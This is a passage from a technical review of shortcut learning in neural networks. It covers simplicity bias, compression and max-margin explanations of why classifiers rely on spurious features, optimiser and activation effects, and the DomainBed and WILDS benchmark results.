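*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguished a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one experiment, the core feature indicated the right label 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times larger. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would. This excess reliance grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units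 than in purely linear ones.

They then drew a circle and a square in each picture and used the colour of each shape to encode one feature. ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, relied too heavily on the colour of the larger shape, even when it was the less predictive feature. This may help explain shortcuts based on backgrounds in animal photographs, where the background usually covers more of the picture than the animal does.

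A toy model in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows how size and reliability combine. The input has two numbers,

x = (β_c · y, β_s · a),

where y is the label, a is a spurious attribute that equals y with probability α, and β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core and spurious features. At the start of training, gradient descent pushes the two weights in proportion to β_c and β_s(2α − 1). The spurious feature therefore leads when

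β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

If the spurious attribute agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, it leads when it is more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature. At 60 per cent agreement, it must be more than five times as strong. In simulations, the way the model learned the minority examples changed at the threshold this condition predicts. The lead can fade if a linear model trains for long enough, which may be why Hermann and Mobahi's linear networks showed little bias.

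### Infrared images of tissue

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, suggests that something similar happens outside artificial data. It compared two sets of images of the same slices of prostate tissue. One set used ten bands of infrared light, which reveal the tissue's chemistry. The other used ordinary colour photographs of the slices after staining with standard dyes. The study trained a ResNet-50 on each set to detect tumours and tested it on new patients.

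The infrared images contain more information than the images of stained tissue, but the network trained on them was less accurate, at 76.4 per cent compared with 83.9 per cent. The infrared images did contain the useful information, because when Oh and colleagues used another network to turn them into imitation stained images, a classifier trained on the imitations reached 83.2 per cent.

The infrared classifier relied mostly on the overall spectrum, the equivalent of colour. Retraining it on only the average spectrum of each image, which removes all shapes and textures, lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The same change lowered accuracy on the stained images by more than 20 points. Oh and colleagues conclude that the network hardly learns the structure of the tissue because the spectrum is so easy to learn and so informative. This evidence is less direct than that from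 the artificial experiments, since nobody controlled how predictive each feature was, and the test patients came from the same study. But the comparison is unusually clean because both sets of images show the same tissue.

### Counting the cost in bits

Simplicity bias alone cannot explain when a network will abandon a shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose an explanation based on data compression. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of N examples to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can first transmit a rule for predicting the labels, then send corrections where the rule is wrong. A simple rule takes few bits to transmit but may need many corrections.

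In this theory, a network learns the rule p with the lowest total cost,

L(p) + N · D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p. D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per example because p predicts labels less well than the true relation between inputs and labels does. Some labels may be random even given the input, but transmitting that randomness takes the same number of bits for every rule, so it doesn't affect the comparison between rules.

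An invented example shows how the choice depends on N. A shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and 0.30 extra bits per example. A core rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.03 extra bits per example. A third rule works out which environment an example comes from, such as a particular hospital, and uses the correlations that hold there. It takes 5,000 bits to describe but no extra bits per example, because it makes the best possible predictions in training.

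| Training examples | Shortcut | Core rule | Environment-reading rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **400** | 1,030 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 3,100 | **1,300** | 5,000 |
| 200,000 | 60,100 | 7,000 | **5,000** |

The core rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.27 bits per example, so it overtakes the shortcut at 900 / 0.27 ≈ 3,300 examples. The environment-reading rule takes 4,000 more bits than the core rule and saves a further 0.03 bits per example, so it overtakes the core rule at 4,000 / 0.03 ≈ 133,000 examples. Between these two sizes, the learner picks the core rule, which also works in other environments. More data helps at first because it makes the total description longer with the shortcut than with the core rule, but beyond about 133,000 examples it makes the network less robust.

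If the shortcut were more reliable and needed only 0.035 extra bits per example, the learner would not choose the core rule at any amount of data. The shortcut would take fewer total bits than the core rule up to 180,000 examples, and by then the environment-reading rule would already take fewer than both.

Both explanations of OOD failure appear in this formula. The data determine N and the extra bits, and the learner determines the length of each rule's description.

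### Testing the compression account

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues needed the description cost of each rule for a real network. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature was informative, and recorded how much worse each network predicted the next examples than the final network did:

L(p_N) ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

Here pᵢ is the network trained on the examples before the i-th, and p_N is the final one. A rule is simple by this measure if the network needs few examples to learn it. In practice they retrained only at selected dataset sizes, because training a new network for every example would take too long.

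The task was a variant of Coloured MNIST. In one setting, colour agreed with the label 75 per cent of the time and the digit's shape always did. Colour is easier to learn but leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label per example, so the theory predicts a switch from colour to shape as the amount of data grows.

The other setting tested whether more data can make a network less robust. Shape predicted the label correctly only 85 per cent of the time. Colour alone was useless, because its relationship to the label reversed between two equally common environments. But each picture had a watermark in its last column of pixels, drawn from a different set of 50 patterns for each environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify a picture's environment and then use colour to predict the label without error. The theory predicts that networks will use shape at moderate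 dataset sizes and switch to the watermark and colour when they have enough examples.

In both settings, the networks switched features close to the predicted dataset sizes. When Marty and colleagues made colour less reliable, the networks stopped using it earlier, and when they added more watermark patterns, the networks started using them later. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks changed over gradually and used both features for a while, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

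This strongly supports the theory, but in a narrow setting. The networks were small and fully connected, and the pictures had three features that the experimenters could control separately. The predictions also required training networks on each feature alone, which is impossible for a shortcut nobody has identified.

The 2020 experiment with the noisy linear feature is harder to explain with this theory. That feature gave no information about the label in about 10 per cent of the examples, so encoding the labels with it takes about 0.1 extra bits per example, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. The theory fits only if those networks needed at least 4,000 more bits to learn the 7-slab rule than the linear one. That is possible, since a network can need thousands of examples to find a rule that takes one line to write down, but nobody seems to have measured the difference.

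### Changing the activation function

If simplicity bias comes from the learner, changing the learner should change which feature it uses. Teney and colleagues changed only the activation function, usually ReLU or something similar, replacing it with an adjustable curve of about 50 straight segments. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed curve, and an outer loop altered the curve to improve the network's score on separate validation data. Each round started the network from new random parameters so that the curve would work for more than one network.

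The experiment used pictures like those in the 2020 study, each joining a digit to a photograph, but with ten classes. A ReLU network relied on the digits, and its accuracy from the photographs alone was no better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The same architecture, trained on the same pictures, relied much more on the photographs when its activation function was chosen to favour them. An activation function chosen to favour digits had the opposite effect.

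The experiment shows that gradient descent does not always lead to a preference for digits, but the method is a limited remedy for shortcuts. To choose the curve, Teney and colleagues needed validation pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so they had to know which feature they wanted. And with enough training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits.

Weakening the simplicity bias does not always help. On four standard image-classification datasets, the learned activation functions hardly improved on ReLU, and those that started as ReLU ended up close to a smooth version of it already in common use. On tabular data, where a small change in one column can abruptly change the answer, the learned activation functions clearly outperformed ReLU and produced more complex functions. Researchers may have settled on ReLU partly because they developed networks on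 images, where its bias works well.

### Changing the optimiser

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, kept the architecture fixed and changed the optimiser. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the classic method, with Muon, a faster one that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model. Both start from the gradient, which says how to change the parameters to reduce the loss. For a matrix of parameters, one can write the gradient as

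G = U S Vᵀ,

where U and V contain a set of independent directions and S says how strong the gradient is in each. SGD takes larger steps in the stronger directions. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ, so it takes equal steps in all of them.

In a simple linear network, gradient descent needs time proportional to 1/s to learn a component of strength s, so it begins with a simple solution made of the strong components and adds the weak ones later. A simplified version of Muon lacks this tendency. It learns all components at the same speed and needs time proportional to √s. If two components have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one, while simplified Muon learns the weak one in half the time it needs for the strong one.

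Earlier studies had suggested that Muon would help against spurious features, since SGD would learn the shortcut first. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this by training networks on handwritten digits with an extra bright pixel whose position also revealed the label, then measuring accuracy on digits without the pixel. At the standard brightness, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon because it relied on the digit's shape for longer before it began to use the pixel. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better, because SGD now learned the pixel first while Muon learned both features together.

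Therefore, neither optimiser is better against spurious features in general. The comparison uses each network at the point in training where it performs best. Finding that point requires test pictures without the shortcut, so a developer with only in-distribution data would not know when to stop training.

The result also complicates the meaning of "simple". A single pixel in a fixed place is about as simple as a feature can be when simplicity is measured by the number of straight boundaries needed, yet networks trained with SGD relied more on the digit when the pixel was dim. This depended on the strength of the feature's signal, as in the experiments that varied the size of shapes in a picture.

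Losing the bias can also hurt when the data contain no spurious feature. Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to continue sequences that count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The network trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, almost as well as in steps of 2. The network trained with Muon could not, apparently because it had learned the steps more separately, without the rule they share. These experiments are tiny compared with language model training, and whether the same happens at that scale is unknown.

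Another approach keeps the bias and uses it repeatedly. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes training a network, identifying the strongest directions in its weights, and training again while blocking changes in those directions. Each round forces the network to learn something new, and in a test with extreme simplicity bias, this was enough for it to learn the complex features. The method doesn't require knowing the shortcut in advance, but someone still has to decide which of the learned features to trust, and the training data may not be enough to decide this.

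## Shortcuts taken when the core feature is just as simple (from 2020)

Nagarajan and colleagues set out to explain why networks rely on spurious features even when the core feature is easy to learn and fully determines the label. Simplicity bias can explain why a network prefers an easy shortcut to a difficult core feature, but not why it uses a shortcut when both are easy. Another explanation is that the core feature leaves some labels uncertain. This is true of Coloured MNIST, where some labels are randomly flipped, but not of cows and camels, where the animal's shape always determines the label.

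They considered only tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core feature predicts every label, a linear boundary can separate the classes, and the core feature has the same distribution in training and testing. The spurious feature has only two values in training and occupies its own part of the input. Within each class, it is unrelated to the core feature, so a grass background does not help predict a cow's shape. Their experiment with handwritten digits and an artificial background meets these conditions, yet test accuracy fell as the background became more predictive in training.

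### Four points and no shortcut

The simplest task of this kind takes two numbers as input. The core feature x_c equals the label y, which is +1 or −1. The spurious feature x_s equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Every example is therefore at one of four points, corresponding to cows on grass, camels on sand, cows on sand and camels on grass.

A linear classifier computes w_c · x_c + w_s · x_s and predicts the sign of the result. An example's margin is this result multiplied by y, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. For the four points, it minimises w_c² + w_s² subject to

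w_c + w_s ≥ 1 (majority examples)
w_c − w_s ≥ 1 (minority examples).

Adding the two conditions gives w_c ≥ 1, so the solution is w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. The classifier ignores the background no matter how strong the correlation is, as long as the training data contain at least one minority example.

This is surprising because ordinary training of a linear classifier approaches the max-margin classifier. The usual loss keeps falling as margins grow, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, and the examples closest to the boundary come to dominate the loss. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, when a linear boundary can separate the classes, the direction of the weights converges to the max-margin solution. A standard learner trained on the four-point dataset therefore doesn't use the shortcut in the long run, despite the spurious correlation, so real data must contain something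 else that leads learners to use shortcuts.

### Why fitting more examples favours the shortcut

In the four-point dataset, all cows have the same shape. Real cows vary, and a classifier needs larger weights to fit more of them. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits and small photographs by fitting max-margin classifiers to training sets of increasing size. The norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, grew with the number of examples. They suspect this happens because larger samples include rarer and harder examples, but they don't prove that it must happen.

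Let N_all be the smallest norm that gives every training example a margin of 1 using only the core feature, and let N_min be the same for the minority examples alone. Suppose the spurious feature is +1 or −1. A classifier can then fit the data in two ways:

- Use only the core feature, at a squared norm of N_all².
- Give the spurious feature a weight of 1, which provides the majority examples with the margin they need. This lowers the margin of each minority example by 1, so the core weights must contribute a margin of 2 there. The squared norm is 1 + 4N_min².

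The second way also requires that the core weights fitted to the minority don't misclassify the majority. If N_all is 100 and N_min is 4, the squared norm is 10,000 for the core feature alone and 65 for the combination, so the max-margin classifier uses the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues call this gap between the norms a geometric skew.

The same reasoning gives limits on the spurious weight w_s. A positive weight below 1 adds at most w_s to any margin, so the core weights must contribute at least 1 − w_s on every example. This takes a norm of at least (1 − w_s)N_all. The max-margin classifier has the smallest norm of all, so it can't exceed the norm of the combination:

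(1 − w_s) · N_all ≤ √(1 + 4N_min²).

Write r for N_min / N_all. When N_all is large, this says that w_s is at least about 1 − 2r. For an upper limit, note that the minority examples need a margin of 1 + w_s from the core weights, at a norm of at least (1 + w_s)N_min. That can't exceed N_all, so w_s is at most 1/r − 1. Theorem 1 of the paper states these limits with a looser lower bound:

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

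| r | Lower bound in Theorem 1 | Lower bound from the derivation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.60 | about 0.92 | 24 |
| 0.9 | −0.90 | about −0.80 | 0.11 |

At r = 0.04, only the lower bound is informative. Reversing the background changes a margin by 2w_s, so a weight of 0.6 is enough to turn a margin of 1 into −0.2, which is a misclassification. At r = 0.9, only the upper bound is informative, and reversing the background leaves a margin of at least 0.78. In the four-point dataset, the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, so r is 1 and the upper bound is zero.

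Nagarajan and colleagues also showed the effect on records of people's height, weight and habits, labelled by level of obesity. In the original data, whether someone used public transport had little relation to the label. A max-margin classifier gave it almost no weight and classified every test example correctly. They then chose a training set in which transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. Transport's share of the weight norm rose from 0.008 to 0.12. Accuracy was 99.5 per cent on test examples where transport agreed with the label and 57.2 per cent where it did not.

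Geometric skew can also arise without an obvious spurious feature. In another experiment, the researchers tinted almost all of 18,000 pictures of cats and dogs blue and about 20 of them green, regardless of the animal. Colour did not predict the label, but a network's accuracy still dropped by at least 20 percentage points when every test picture was green. Their explanation is that subtracting the green channel from the blue one leaves a slightly dimmer copy of a blue picture but a negative of a green one, so a pattern that indicates "cat" in blue pictures after the subtraction can indicate "dog" in green ones. The green pictures act as a very small minority group, and the drop was smaller when they made up a tenth of the training data.

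### A head start that fades slowly

A linear classifier reaches the max-margin solution only if training never ends. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained one on the four points for a realistic time, it did give weight to the spurious feature, and it gave more weight when p was higher.

The cause is the start of training. With all weights at zero, every example has the same loss, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average of y times the feature. For the core feature, this average is 1. For the spurious feature, it is

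p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−1) = 2p − 1.

If the background agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, the spurious weight starts at 80 per cent of the core weight. The early-training condition in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* multiplies the same factor by the strength of the spurious feature.

Later steps correct this only slowly, because the gradient shrinks as the loss falls. For the loss e^(−margin) and infinitesimal steps, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the four-point case exactly. After training for time t,

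w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt)
w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The table gives the resulting ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight.

| Training time t | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The spurious weight never decreases. At p = 0.9 it rises towards ½ ln 9, or about 1.1, while the core weight keeps growing roughly as ln t. The ratio of spurious to core weight therefore falls only as 1/ln t, so training a hundred times longer, from t = 10,000 to t = 1,000,000, reduces it by about a third. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew because it depends on how often each kind of example occurs rather than where the examples lie.

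The statistical skew causes no mistakes on the four points, since the core weight is always larger than the spurious weight, but it makes the classifier vulnerable to a stronger spurious feature. At p = 0.9 and t = 100, a misleading background has to be about four times as strong as in training to reverse the prediction. In real data, some animals are harder to recognise than others, so a weaker background could be enough.

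To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, they built training sets that differed in how often examples appeared but not in their geometry. They took 30,000 handwritten digits and made two versions of each, one with a background that agreed with the label and one with a background that did not. These 60,000 pictures formed the control set, which has neither skew. They then duplicated the pictures whose background agreed with the label until this majority outnumbered the minority ten to one. Duplicates lie at the same points as the originals, so they don't change the max-margin classifier.

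A fully connected network trained on the set with duplicates lost more accuracy when the background changed than one trained on the control set. The same happened with a convolutional network on small photographs with an added coloured line. That network was not fully robust even when trained on the control photographs, so the two skews probably don't cover every cause of failure in deep networks. However, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that removing both skews stops linear classifiers from relying on the spurious feature in these easy tasks.

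Each skew needs a different remedy. Repeating the minority examples, or giving them more weight in the loss, balances the frequencies but doesn't change the geometry. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, speeds up convergence to the max-margin solution, but that solution may use the shortcut too. One suggested remedy for a geometric skew is to require a larger margin on the minority than on the majority, which makes the minority harder to fit. This requires knowing which examples are in the minority.

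### Why larger networks can do worse on minority groups

The failure of reweighting is easiest to see in large models. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of different sizes on the celebrity faces and pasted birds used to test group DRO, weighting the loss so that every group counted equally. They focused on overparameterised models, which are larger than needed to fit every training example.

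On the faces, the narrowest network misclassified 25.6 per cent of the worst group of test images. Widening the network reduced the average error but raised the worst-group error above 60 per cent. On the birds, the models were linear classifiers given different numbers of random features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6 per cent, with 90 features, and every model large enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error of at least 42.4 per cent. Without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

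The small models could not memorise the minority examples, so the extra weight on those examples forced them to find a rule that worked for every group. The large models could fit the majority with the shortcut and memorise the rest. Sagawa and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation, where larger models no longer did worse if the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size.

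Their theory treats memorisation as a cost, much as the geometric skew does. Each input has a core feature, a spurious feature and many noise features, which differ from one example to the next. With enough noise features, a linear classifier can fit one example by giving weight to its particular noise, with almost no effect on any other. Each example memorised this way adds roughly a fixed amount to the squared norm, so that

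squared norm using the shortcut ≤ a + b · n_min
squared norm using the core feature ≥ c · n,

where n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the total number, and a, b and c do not depend on either number. The core feature in this model is noisy, so a classifier that uses it must memorise some fraction of the whole dataset. The shortcut is nearly noiseless, so a classifier that uses it has to memorise only the minority. If the minority is small enough, the shortcut needs a smaller norm.

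Sagawa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions and with at most one minority example in 2,001, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. In a comparable case, a reweighted model with no noise features to memorise misclassifies less than a quarter. One in 2,001 is an extreme proportion, but in their simulations large models already did worse when the minority made up 10 per cent of the examples.

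This also explains why reweighting stops working. The max-margin classifier has to put every training example on the correct side with a margin of 1, and multiplying an example's loss by ten doesn't change that requirement. Discarding majority examples does change it, because a classifier based on the core feature would then have fewer examples to memorise. When Sagawa and colleagues balanced the face dataset by discarding all but 3.4 per cent of it, a large network's worst-group error fell to 15.1 per cent. Its average error was 11.1 per cent, about the same as the 11.3 per cent for the small network trained on the full dataset.

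Later work supports the role of memorisation. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) shows that a model normally starts with the spurious feature but later has to shift to the core feature to fit the minority. When the training data also contains noise that can identify individual examples, the model memorises the minority and can fit it without shifting. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small share of the units in trained networks was responsible for fitting the minority examples. Intervening on those units greatly reduced accuracy on the minority but hardly affected accuracy on the majority.

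The harm from larger models is specific to this kind of data and training. Sagawa and colleagues note that larger models had been more robust to some other distribution shifts. In their own experiments, larger models did better on every group once the data were balanced.

### Changing the loss instead of the data

Because the core feature in that theory is noisy, even the best possible classifier for the training data would use the shortcut to some extent. The explanation also seems to require a model with more parameters than training examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) removed both conditions in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They argue that the preference for large margins is enough to produce shortcuts.

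Each input in their example has 300 numbers. One is the core feature, which equals the label. Another is a spurious feature, which matches the label in 90 per cent of the training examples and is multiplied by 10. The other 298 are noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples, so it had fewer parameters than examples. It could have classified all of them correctly using the core feature alone.

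The classifier reached 100 per cent accuracy in training but stayed below 40 per cent on test data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. Test accuracy was about 90 per cent on examples where the spurious feature agreed with the label and about 30 per cent where it did not. The training loss was around one billionth, so the poor test accuracy was not just a result of stopping training too early.

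A rough calculation shows why the max-margin classifier would do this. Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, so the squared norm is 1. Suppose instead that the spurious feature is B times as strong as the core feature, k minority examples contradict it, and there are d noise features. A weight of 1/B on the spurious feature gives the majority a margin of 1. The noise must then add a margin of 2 to each minority example, which takes a squared norm of about 4k/d if the examples don't interfere with one another. The total is

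1/B² + 4k/d,

which is less than 1 when B is large and k is much smaller than d. The theorem in the paper takes the interference into account. It therefore requires d to exceed k by a factor that grows slowly with the number of examples, and it requires k to be less than a tenth of that number. Under these conditions, the max-margin classifier relies on the shortcut more than on the core feature, and its accuracy on new minority examples is no better than chance.

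This result is stronger than Theorem 1 of Nagarajan and colleagues in one respect. A positive spurious weight doesn't always cause errors, and Puli and colleagues give an example of a classifier that has one and still gets every test example right. But the shortcut in their own example is "just as simple" as the core feature only in that both are linear. The shortcut is also ten times stronger, so the example doesn't show that a network would use a shortcut with no advantage over the core feature.

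The proposed remedy is to train for equal margins instead of large ones. The core feature equals the label, so a classifier that uses only this feature gives every example the same margin. Using the shortcut too raises the margin on majority examples and lowers it on minority examples. Puli and colleagues prove that if a linear classifier gives all examples the same margin b, and there are more examples than parameters, it must use the core feature alone. Subtracting a weight of b on the core feature from that classifier's weights leaves weights that output zero on every training input. With more random inputs than dimensions, only all-zero weights can do that.

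One loss with this tendency adds a penalty to the usual one:

log(1 + e^(−m)) + λm²,

where m is the margin. The usual loss, without the penalty, keeps falling as m increases. With λ = 0.1, the lowest loss is at a margin of about 1.2, so training pulls all examples towards that value. Earlier researchers had proposed this penalty under the name spectral decoupling, for a different reason.

Puli and colleagues tested it on Waterbirds, the celebrity faces and a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They compared it with ERM and with Just Train Twice, a method that trains one network normally and then another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The table gives worst-group accuracy, first when they tuned each method using group labels on validation data and then when they tuned it without them.

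| Method | Faces, with group labels | Birds, with group labels | Comments, with group labels | Faces, without | Birds, without | Comments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 71.7% | 69.9% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| Margin penalty | 81.4% | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

Without group labels, as is usual when nobody has identified the shortcut, the penalty still beat ERM by 7 to 13 points, while Just Train Twice did worse than ERM on two of the three datasets. The data and architecture were the same as for ERM, so this is good evidence that the loss contributes to the failure. But the figures are averages of only two runs, and ERM's score on the faces varied by more than nine points. Tuning the learning rate and weight decay also changed ERM's worst-group accuracy on the faces by more than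 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of these settings, like the penalty, keep the margins from growing.

Their proof also doesn't cover these networks. A network with more parameters than examples can give every example the same margin in many ways, including by memorising the minority examples. This may be why the penalty reduced the failure without eliminating it.

### What happens during training

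The max-margin results describe the end of training, but *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof about a nonlinear network throughout training. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. No linear classifier can compute this rule, which is known as XOR. The third number is the spurious feature, and it differs from the label in a fraction λ of the examples.

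The core feature is harder than the shortcut here, unlike in the four-point dataset. But the proof shows how a shortcut can hold back a core feature even when the network cannot memorise anything, since every training step uses new examples. The weight on the spurious feature grows exponentially at first, and the majority examples soon have large margins. An example with margin m affects the gradient in proportion to

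1 / (1 + e^m),

which is 0.5 at a margin of zero and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Most of the data then contribute almost nothing to learning, and the few remaining minority examples are not enough for the network to learn XOR.

As d grows, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the majority and zero on the minority. This happens even when the network has about as much data as a similar network needs to learn XOR without a spurious feature. Earlier work had proposed that features learned early leave little gradient for learning others. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this for a network trained by standard SGD, without simplifying the network or training its layers separately.

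The full proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority's share must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. If the share stays constant, the paper's preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR but also keeps the spurious feature, with some units computing XOR and others the spurious feature. More training may therefore add the core feature without removing the spurious one.

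The balance also depends on the optimiser. When Dragutinović and colleagues added a telltale pixel to each digit, the network trained with SGD ended up relying more on the digit, and the one trained with Muon more on the pixel. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared SGD with Adam, another common optimiser, on pictures that join a digit to a photograph. Worst-group accuracy was 0.8 per cent with SGD and 14.2 per cent with Adam. Decoding the core feature from the networks' internal features gave scores of 71.0 per cent for SGD and 84.7 per cent for Adam, so both networks had learned a good deal about the photographs without using it in their predictions.

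Developers who choose models by their in-distribution test scores won't necessarily avoid the shortcut either. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that there can be a trade-off between relying less on a spurious feature and low test loss on data like the training data.

In the linear tasks with a perfect core feature, classifiers trained by gradient descent rely on the shortcut little or not at all when the dataset is balanced. When the dataset is unbalanced, so that the shortcut correlates with the label, how much they rely on it depends on whether training favours small weights or equal margins, and on how long training runs.

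## What the benchmarks measured (from 2020)

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty methods for training networks to handle unfamiliar data. Most of the evidence for each method came from its inventors, who chose their own datasets and tuning procedures. Two large benchmarks then compared some of these methods under common rules, and no method clearly outperformed ordinary training in either.

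### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets. Each dataset has several domains (called "environments" in IRM), which are sources of data such as different cameras or drawing styles. One dataset is Coloured MNIST and another uses Beery's camera-trap pictures. A third, PACS, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. In each test, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks on all but one of a dataset's domains and measured accuracy on the remaining one.

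"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compared ERM with eight other methods, including IRM, group DRO, CORAL and MMD. CORAL and MMD train a network so that its internal features have similar distributions in every domain.

Every method has settings to tune, such as the weight of IRM's penalty, and a developer normally has no data from the test domain to tune them on. Many earlier papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a tuning rule is incomplete, and they tried three rules:

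- Hold back some images from each training domain, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on them.
- Leave out each training domain in turn, and choose the settings that do best on the domains left out.
- Choose the settings that do best on images from the test domain. This is not a fair way to run a benchmark, but it gives an idea of what a method could do if someone tuned it well.

Each method got 20 random choices of settings per test, and the study ran three times, for a total of 45,900 networks. The table gives accuracy on the left-out domains, both averaged over all seven datasets and for Coloured MNIST alone.

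| Method | All, tuned on training domains | All, tuned on left-out training domains | All, tuned on test domain | Coloured MNIST, tuned on training domains | Coloured MNIST, tuned on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
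| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% | 51.8% | 63.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by a full point under any rule. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made the comparison, probably because they used a larger network, stronger augmentation and more careful tuning than earlier studies. They didn't rule out that the other methods could do better.

The Coloured MNIST columns show how much IRM's original success depended on tuning. IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points when tuned on the test domain, but had no advantage when tuned only on training domains. This is because when colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, networks that use colour also score higher on held-back training images, so tuning favours them. IRM's large gain on Coloured MNIST also accounts for its slight lead in the average when tuned on the test domain. On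 the other six datasets, it averaged 1.8 points below ERM.

A later version of DomainBed compared 14 methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) builds a similar benchmark for data that combine several kinds of input. It attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticizes DomainBed, arguing that the usual definition of domain generalization ignores pretraining. Most of DomainBed's networks started with parameters learned from ImageNet, which may already have contained information about a supposedly unseen domain.

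### WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz questioned the value of some of their own datasets, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could just label a few. In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues assembled ten datasets from applications where distribution shifts occur in practice, including tumour detection at a new hospital, animal recognition at new camera traps and code completion in new software projects.

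Measuring how much a shift reduces accuracy requires a baseline to compare the OOD score with. Koh and colleagues consider a network trained on pictures of European wheat fields that does badly on North American ones. The American fields might simply be harder, for example because the plants stand closer together, in which case even a network trained on them would do badly. Where they had enough data, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second network on a mixture that included the test domains and scored both networks on the same test pictures.

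A model can do worse on some groups for reasons other than distribution shift. In records of New York police stops, models that predicted whether a pedestrian had a weapon did much worse for some racial groups and places. Training models specifically on those groups or places did not help, so distribution shift was not the cause.

The table gives results for six of the ten datasets. The first column of scores shows ERM's ID performance for comparison, and the others show OOD performance. The camera-trap scores are macro F1, which gives equal weight to rare and common species, and the rest are accuracies.

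| Task | ERM, ID | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at new camera traps | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Land use in later satellite images, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Reviews by new customers, lowest tenth | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code in new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
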